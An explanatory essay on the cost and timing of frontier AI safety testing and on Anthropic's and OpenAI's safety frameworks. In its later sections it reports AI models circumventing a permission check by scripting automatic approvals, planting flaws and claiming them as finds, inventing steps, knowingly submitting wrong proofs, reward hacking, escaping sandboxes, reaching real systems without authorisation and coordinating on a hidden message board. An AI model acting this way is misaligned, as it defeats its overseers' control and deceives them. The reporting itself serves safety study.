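So far the question has been whether a model can do something. Developers also need to know how often it does something it shouldn't, such as deleting a customer's files. Even if it never does so in *n* test runs, the true rate could be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Suppose the model fails in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

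e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers see no failures in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with that confidence that a failure happens no more than once in 10,000 runs, testers need 30,000 runs without one.

The table prices this at HAL's average of $1.84 a run, at the $10 that AISI paid on average for its long hacking runs, and at $100, about what Irregular paid for its most expensive ones:

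| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At $1.84 a run | At $10 a run | At $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | $552 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,520 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,200 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $30 million | $300 million |

These prices apply only if no run fails. If one does, testers need about 47,000 runs rather than 30,000 to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, it has a different model, so strictly speaking the count starts again. The result also applies only to the kind of work tested. A developer would pay $150 million to support the same claim for 50 kinds of work at $100 a run.

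Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not establish the level of reliability that such software needs. A critical system on an airliner should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running day and night. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates together, because separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

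Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the US led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years of continuous driving.

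Unlike carmakers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and finish 30,000 short tests in a day. But the rule of three works only if the test runs resemble real use. Test cars drive on real roads, whereas AI models are often tested in artificial settings, which, as Chan pointed out, they may recognise as tests.

The same arithmetic affects tests of dangerous abilities. For small numbers of runs, if a model fails all *n* of them, the exact upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After five failures out of five, the true rate could be as high as 45%, and after ten out of ten, it could still be 26%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail all five attempts, but a criminal who tries 50 times, at a cost of $10 an attempt or $500 in total, has a 92% chance of at least one success. Testers can pool results from many similar tasks to get a more precise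 average, but five failures at a particular task don't show that the model is unable to do it.

### People and calendar time

A person has to prepare even an automatic test. Before HAL built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, according to Kapoor and colleagues. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an investigator, that week costs roughly $10,000, about the same as 5,400 average HAL runs. Mistakes can cost even more. HAL's researchers paid for a large set of runs, then discovered that one agent's software had leaked information about the answers and had to discard the results.

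Realistic tasks need still more attention from people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which an agent does one long job, often in the real world. In the paper's own experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The experiment cost $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved it. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its models wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

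The surveyed experiments cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty. Their records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. An expert has to judge the work and decide how much of any success is due to the people who helped the agent past obstacles. Automatic analysis can reduce the reading, but it may miss the odd behaviour that testers are looking for.

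Human baselines, which measure how well or how quickly people do the same tasks, can cost far more than testing the model. RE-Bench's baseline consists of 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours. Assuming an expert costs $100 an hour, the baseline costs up to $56,800, compared with at most $840 in chip rental for a single pass by an AI agent.

Timing human experts costs more on longer tasks, so testers tend to have the least human data on the tasks where they most need it. AISI has timed experts on a little over a third of its short hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest. Paying ten experts to work through the 20-hour attack on "The Last Ones" would cost $20,000 at the same assumed wage, compared with $850 for ten runs of Opus 4.6.

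The price of an uplift trial depends mainly on how many people it needs. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task on their own, and testers want to know whether a model's help would raise this to 40%. The standard calculation gives about 80 people in each group for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If each of the 160 participants works for 40 hours at $50 an hour, wages come to $320,000.

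A trial needs more people when success is rare. If only 5% of novices succeed unaided and testers want to detect a doubling to 10%, they need about 430 people in each group. A small trial that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a doubling in the number of people who could make something dangerous. Wages for the larger trial would be about $1.7 million, an illustrative figure that excludes the costs of the laboratory, its supervisors and the experts who grade the work.

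Expert red-teaming uses fewer people at higher hourly rates. Ten specialists working full-time for two weeks at an assumed $200 an hour would cost $160,000. Finding enough specialists is harder than paying them. When three chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have made their average score more reliable by asking more chemists. But uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of chemists, so halving it would have taken twelve.

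In some tests, the most expensive item is an unpublished software flaw, rather than labour or computing. Axios quotes Canal's price for one as $50,000 to $100,000, which would pay for between 590 and 1,180 runs of "The Last Ones" with Opus 4.6. A flaw is useful in such a test only while it stays unpublished. Once the software's maker announces a repair, a model can read about the flaw online, and the tester has to buy another.

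The $1.7 million in wages for the larger uplift trial equals the cost of less than five hours of delay at Anthropic, using the earlier illustrative figure of $65 million per week. If a trial with 860 participants can't run alongside other work, the developer's main reason to shrink it is to save time.

### Running tests safely

A model that is good at hacking may act on systems outside the test, so developers also have to pay to monitor and contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026 after that summer's incidents, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. The figure varies a good deal with the kind of work.

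The money pays for several layers of checks. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

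If a set of tests costs $320,000 in computing, monitoring that adds 20% costs another $64,000. For evaluations alone, this is a minor expense. But OpenAI requires the same monitoring for reinforcement learning with tools, which uses far more computing than a typical test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. OpenAI would need 5% more computing overall if it monitored a quarter of the total, and 15% more if it monitored three quarters.

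OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was introducing isolated testing environments and restricting models' access to networks and tools. Its later statement describes stronger sandboxes, more barriers between risky work and the internet, and fewer shared services that a model could exploit. The company wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much containment cost. Engineers had to examine each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume, and in mid-August much of that work was still waiting to move to the new systems.

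Safety testing was among the delayed work. Members of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later gave safety and alignment work priority in the move, which limits the loss. Still, a developer that has a dangerous model before it has a secure place to test it may have to postpone the tests that would show how dangerous the model is.

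Containment can also make a test less informative. A real attacker's model can search the internet and download tools, whereas a model in a sealed sandbox has only what the testers put there. They can copy useful websites and software into it, but this takes more staff time, and they may leave out something the model would have used.

Much of the cost of a secure environment comes before the first test. A large developer can spread that cost over thousands of evaluations and use the same environment for training. An outside evaluator that tests a few models a year needs comparable protection for the same models and must pay for it from a much smaller budget.

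## How safety frameworks decide what gets checked

A developer may save hundreds of snapshots of a model during training and can't run a two-month trial on each. It needs rules for deciding which dangers to test for and when a quick test is enough instead of a full assessment. Safety frameworks supply many of these rules. GovAI reports that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI says its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing dangers.

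### Which dangers get tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, gives most attention to three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI must also be able to build or adopt a test that measures it. A danger that fails this last condition may become a "research category". OpenAI develops tests for such a danger but does not promise to test every new model for it.

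Nuclear weapons are now in the research group, partly because nobody can fully study their design outside classified settings. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework altogether. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle it through its terms of service and by watching how people use released models.

OpenAI also saves effort within a category. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones, because biological attacks could be worse, and uses the biological results as indicators for both. A model unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore get less scrutiny than it should.

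Anthropic's list has become shorter too. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentioned cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the policy. Cyber operations had only been on a watch list, and the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to test for them before or after release. But a company can test for more than its framework requires, and outside evaluators examined Mythos Preview's cyberattack capabilities before its limited release in April 2026.

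### Anthropic's fixed schedule

Under Anthropic's first policy, the company was to evaluate its models every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation, and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. If the 1% referred to the cost of a $1 billion training run, it would be $10 million, five times the price of the most expensive set of unpublished software flaws considered earlier.

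These rules lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some of them had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most, and said the extra days had improved the tests.

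The company then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's testers were short of time. More staff might also have helped, although qualified people are hard to find.

Anthropic also dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold margin. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from real attackers, and to estimate informally how much the results might improve with further training. Anthropic explained that specific methods soon go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be.

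From then until February 2026, Anthropic checked models in two stages. It first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a model met neither condition, it needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

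In a comprehensive assessment, staff had to work out how attackers might use the model, test it with its safeguards removed, put realistic effort into eliciting its capabilities, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of testing. Ideally they would finish within about a month.

In the policy, Anthropic put growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024 at about 4.2-fold a year and growth in the efficiency of algorithms at 2.8-fold, which together imply that effective compute grew 11.8-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln(4)/ln(11.8) = 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. Either condition would therefore have led to about two comprehensive assessments a year. A model with three times the effective compute of the last one assessed, released five months later, would have needed only the preliminary check.

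### From the schedule to Risk Reports

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, has no numerical trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

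The reports cover more than the old assessments did. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's safeguards and security as well as its models' abilities, and rates the overall risk from each of four dangers. The highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July, allows a Risk Report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make thorough reports easier to write, because staff won't have to add last-minute changes. A model released just after the cut-off might not be covered by a Risk Report for about seven months, unless it was capable enough to need a separate analysis. It would still get a system card at release.

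Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was the collective action problem, but it also gave reasons that concern the checks themselves. It wrote that it could not say in detail, so far in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It had also found lists of required safeguards too rigid. According to GovAI, another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

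### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI separates "scalable evaluations", which are automated, from "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. Every model its framework covers goes through the automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has passed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores are low enough, the model may not get a deep dive.

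OpenAI can now improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and relies on automated tests to keep up. It also wants occasional deep dives to confirm that those tests still work. The automated tests need not be weak, since OpenAI says it runs them with the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses.

Screening saves a lot of money while few models fail the screen. Suppose the automated tests cost $50,000 and a deep dive costs $1.7 million, the wages for the larger uplift trial described earlier. If one model in twenty needs the deep dive, the average cost per model is:

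$50,000 + 0.05 × $1.7 million = $135,000

If every model needs the trial, the average cost is $1.75 million, about thirteen times as much, and every release may also have to wait for it.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the framework remains the foundation of its approach. When it assessed its Astra model that summer, it used the same definition of "Critical" cyber ability as in April 2025.

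OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a regular check. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its safety report for its most capable models covered by EU law. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. It may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model. The exemption for a model about to be replaced avoids wasted work, but a company that releases models often could use it much of the time.

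The main rules compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an assessment | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements | The calendar, or a significant increase in ability or risk | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Frequency | About twice a year at past rates of progress | Every three to six months | Each covered deployment |
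| Quick screen | Comparison with the last fully assessed model | No set screen | Automated tests with preset scores |
| Slower studies | Part of every comprehensive assessment | At Anthropic's discretion | When the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust in some cases | Chief executive or a delegate |

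OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group, though the company's board can reverse those decisions. The group also tries to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Similarly, under Anthropic's older policy, if several temporary safeguards met the policy's standard, the company would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. At both companies, the person with the most power to end a check early is also responsible for revenue.

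### When a rival does less

Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

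Before Version 3, GovAI explains, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them. It now promises less but will do more under certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that it leads in developing a model capable of automating top-level research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors close to such a model have good safeguards, it will also delay where necessary to match them.

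Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about models and safeguards that its competitors keep secret. A third promise is easier to apply and makes cost an explicit part of the standard. If a single competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and it won't necessarily delay a release.

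OpenAI may also weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune summarised the policy as willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so. That is a fair warning about where the policy could lead, but it omits these conditions. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is a better protection than anything in Anthropic's second version, but OpenAI could meet it by staying slightly ahead of a careless rival.

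These clauses are about safeguards, and none permits a developer to skip tests because a rival has skipped them. But a developer that expects to use one of these clauses has less reason to pay for a slow study, since the result may no longer determine which safeguards it needs.

### Why developers assume dangers they cannot rule out

Ruling out a danger takes little effort while models are weak. Anthropic, for example, could test an early model on a range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, rather than test directly whether it could automate AI research. A model that failed these tasks was clearly unable to do the harder job.

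When models begin to pass the easier test, it can no longer rule out the danger, but a pass doesn't show that the danger is present. A model may answer every question in a virology exam and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. To find out, testers need experts or an uplift trial with hundreds of participants. The results may be unclear, and the developer may have a newer model by the time they are ready.

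A developer can stop trying to determine whether a model is dangerous and act as if it were. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required this when the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The company then had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model was not close to the next threshold. Anthropic foresaw a long period in which it might have to do this for models that were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold.

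In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high.

OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

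This time OpenAI reached an answer quickly, concluding by 1 September that Astra met the threshold. It had built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a part of Google's Chrome browser, so that the model could not rely on remembered answers. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system.

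Testers can demonstrate hacking more directly than they can demonstrate help with biological weapons. A few successful attacks in a sandbox are good evidence that a model can hack. Nobody can demonstrate a biological weapon in the same way, so testers have to compare groups of people doing safer tasks and estimate how much the model would help with the real one. A developer may go years without being able to confirm the biological danger or rule it out.

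A similar problem arose with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy required such an analysis only for models that passed the threshold.

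### What the precaution costs

Safeguards usually cost more than the test they replace. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers blocking dangerous biological content account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. For a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to run over its commercial life, that would be about $50 million, compared with $1.7 million in wages for the larger uplift trial.

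Security adds to the cost. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. For a company of 2,000 people, that is 100 to 200 employees, or $50 million to $100 million a year at the $500,000 per employee assumed earlier. Much of this spending would be worthwhile even without the standard.

So why not run the trial first? Let *S* be the cost of the safeguards, *R* the direct cost of the study, *D* the cost of any delay and *q* the chance that the study rules out the danger. Running the study before release saves money only if:

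*q* × *S* > *R* + *D*

If the safeguards cost $50 million (*S*) and the study causes no delay, the study is worth running if it has more than a 3.4% chance of ruling out the danger. But under the earlier assumption about Anthropic, a one-week delay costs $65 million, which is more than the safeguards cost. The developer would then lose money by waiting even if it were certain that the study would rule out the danger.

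More expensive safeguards would justify a longer wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Suppose safeguards took 20% of the $1 billion, the proportion OpenAI estimated for monitoring its internal work. A study certain to succeed would then be worth a delay of about three weeks, and one with a 50% chance of success would be worth a week and a half, so a two-month trial would still be too slow.

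The calculation leaves out customers' frustration and the savings from reusing safeguards. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It also expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built, so the second model a company treats as dangerous costs less to protect than the first.

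A developer can also release the model with safeguards and run the trial afterwards. This doesn't delay the release, and the developer might be able to remove the safeguards later. If the safeguards work, this is often better for the public than a rushed attempt to rule out the danger.

Showing that safeguards work also takes testing. Under its older policy, Anthropic had to demonstrate through red-teaming that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would find and fix weaknesses quickly. The policy didn't set a number of hours or a pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, similarly argues that OpenAI's framework generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". A developer that replaces a slow test of the model with a quick test of the safeguards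 saves time but may not make anyone safer.

Precaution also depends on whether the developer can afford the safeguards. Under Anthropic's older policy, if the company couldn't rule out that a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, it would have had to hold the model back or provide at least enough security to stop foreign governments from stealing it. GovAI says Anthropic came to consider some of its commitments too expensive to meet alone. Version 3 of the policy turned this level of security into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thus accepted the cost of precaution for biological risks, but withdrew from a similar and much more expensive obligation before having to meet it.

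### Whether flexible rules let cost set the standard

In 2025, Anthropic defended flexibility by arguing that its strictest measures should go to the models that pose the greatest risk, with fewer burdens on the rest. Its experience in 2024 supports flexibility. When it had to evaluate models every three months, it finished nearly on time, but the evaluations lacked basic techniques. A good test every six months may be more useful than a poor one every three. Tests chosen years in advance can also miss new dangers.

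The newer rules have improved some things. Risk Reports cover certain models that only Anthropic's staff use. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are also dangerous, it must explain this publicly and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably for reasons like these. They thought it was better for a company to admit its limits than to leave promises in place that it would not honour.

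But a fixed rule makes failures visible. Anthropic could report being three days late only because it had set a date. It still has a deadline for Risk Reports, but outsiders could not easily prove that it was wrong to decide a new model was not "significantly more capable" than an old one. The policy guarantees outside review only if the trust requests it, or if a model can automate top-level research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. GovAI's reviewers say the company is largely "grading its own homework", and suggest it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

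The case for flexibility is stronger for the choice of tests than for the amount of effort. The best test for a new model may not exist when a company writes its policy, but a tester under pressure to finish can use a smaller token budget or fewer experts. Anthropic's 1% rule was crude, since the right amount of effort depends on the attacker, but it prevented the company from spending almost nothing. Neither company's current framework sets a minimum token budget or number of expert hours. Developers could keep their flexibility and still publish the token budget and expert hours for each test, so outsiders could judge whether a model had failed or the testers had stopped too soon.

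## Whether competition has shortened or narrowed testing

Developers rarely publish how long testers had with a model, so most of the evidence on whether competition has cut testing comes from anonymous staff, outside evaluators and companies' accounts of their own mistakes. It shows fairly clearly that some testers have had less time and that some checks have fallen behind the work they should cover. The reasons are harder to establish. Competition does not always stop developers from taking time for safety. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their most valuable work for weeks to make it safer.

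### From six months to a few days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, after testing GPT-4, released in 2023, for six months. People involved told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The report had eight sources, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that OpenAI also faced new Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek.

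Six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, whereas "days" was the time particular staff and outside groups had with o3. Other people may have spent weeks testing earlier versions of o3 before those testers began. OpenAI had also tested two similar models, o1 and o3-mini, only months before, so less about o3 was new. Testing time per model probably fell a lot, but these figures can't be used to work out by how much.

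To learn how dangerous a model could become, testers can fine-tune it by training it further on specialised material, such as a custom set of biology data. This takes outside experts as well as computing. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. Faster automated testing can't fully explain the missing tests, because testing a model as it stands doesn't measure what further training would add.

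Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests and said it documents its methods openly. A former technical staff member objected that the company was testing "checkpoints", or snapshots of a model, and then releasing a later version. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical.

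In July 2026, fifteen months after the Financial Times report, outside evaluators told Axios that testing windows had shrunk from weeks to days. They were describing other developers as well as OpenAI, so the shorter windows were not limited to one launch.

Some companies have also released models before explaining how they tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor, but people deciding whether to use a model in its first weeks can't check whether it was. A developer that doesn't have to publish a report at launch also has less reason to finish the tests by then.

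### Slow studies on an earlier version

Anthropic has said that it ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because of "their longer time requirement". This is the practice the former OpenAI employee criticised. Staff picked the snapshot using automated test results and their own knowledge of how the versions differed. They ran the automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score from any of them, which guards against a late drop in performance, but they ran each of the slower studies on only one snapshot.

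The comparison works only if the automated tests are hard enough to distinguish the versions. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview "saturates" many of its most concrete tests, meaning it scores close to the maximum. If one snapshot gets 96% of the questions right and a later one gets 97%, the later snapshot might be slightly or far more capable.

This matters most for Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which covers help with new weapons far worse than any past catastrophe. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, relying heavily on human experts who found that the model over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. No participant in the related uplift trial produced a plan without critical flaws. This kind of judgment could improve in the last weeks of training without changing the model's score on a biology exam. A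 developer could check for such improvement cheaply by asking a few of the same experts to repeat part of the exercise on the final version.

Anthropic did not mention rivals in its explanation. It also never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so waiting for the trials to finish would have delayed few sales, though it may have planned the trials before it decided to restrict the model. The substitution is good evidence that calendar time limits what a developer tests, but weak evidence that competition sets the limit.

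### One day before internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The 24-hour review therefore added a check, though a short one. During the review, only a small group could use the model in tools such as Claude Code, which let it act on a computer. Meanwhile, staff from the teams working on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

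One check was an automated audit, in which another model staged situations that might provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated the audit on a variant of Mythos Preview in which they had suppressed the internal signs that it recognised a test. They also replayed a week of coding requests from Anthropic's staff to see how the new model would handle them. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then read a single recommendation before allowing wider use.

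The reviewers found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

The worst behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Monitoring caught one early version that, unable to switch off its permission checks, started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission. When staff asked them to find security flaws, early versions occasionally planted flaws in the software and reported them as discoveries, though only inside a sandbox. Anthropic writes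 that when it first deployed these versions, it did not know how risky they were.

It is unclear how much of this a longer review would have caught. Anthropic admits that the 24-hour limit "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". But its automated auditor also had difficulty imitating very long working sessions, where the trouble arose, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks that a whole company would give the model. A second day would have produced more transcripts without making them much more realistic. Expanding the group of users gradually over a week, under close monitoring, might have helped more. The schedule might have allowed this, since the limited release to partners came six weeks after internal use began.

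Anthropic intends to repeat the review for later models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots so that staff can fix technical problems beforehand.

### More work than reviewers could check

The clearest case of checks falling behind comes from training. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", each with a task and a way of scoring it. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point.

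By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, a larger problem that it described that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated systems flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each flag, and staff could not keep up with the flaws. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained the model on its own written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking.

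In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The teams behind the environments tested and repaired them, while others rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments then in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after repair. But it later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

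To find out what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable scoring. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The publicly available models that Anthropic tested the same way didn't misbehave as much. The flaws were far more concentrated than they would be in normal training, but the experiment suggests that the backlog was a safety problem as well as an engineering one.

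Monitoring of evaluations was also thin. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In three incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic discovered the incidents in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to investigate.

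OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It covered only the company's "highest risk workloads", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). For months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about. Both companies extended their monitoring within weeks of the incidents, so they probably did not lack the money to do it earlier. More likely, neither had considered its own tests dangerous enough to watch so closely.

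Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes another gap, in the testing of an unreleased model called Model 2. Staff use it "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Yet it had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

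Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. But according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the review was much shorter than a full one, consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff, and relied mainly on evidence from older snapshots. Mowshowitz accepts that fixing this would be expensive but argues that developers will increasingly have to do it anyway.

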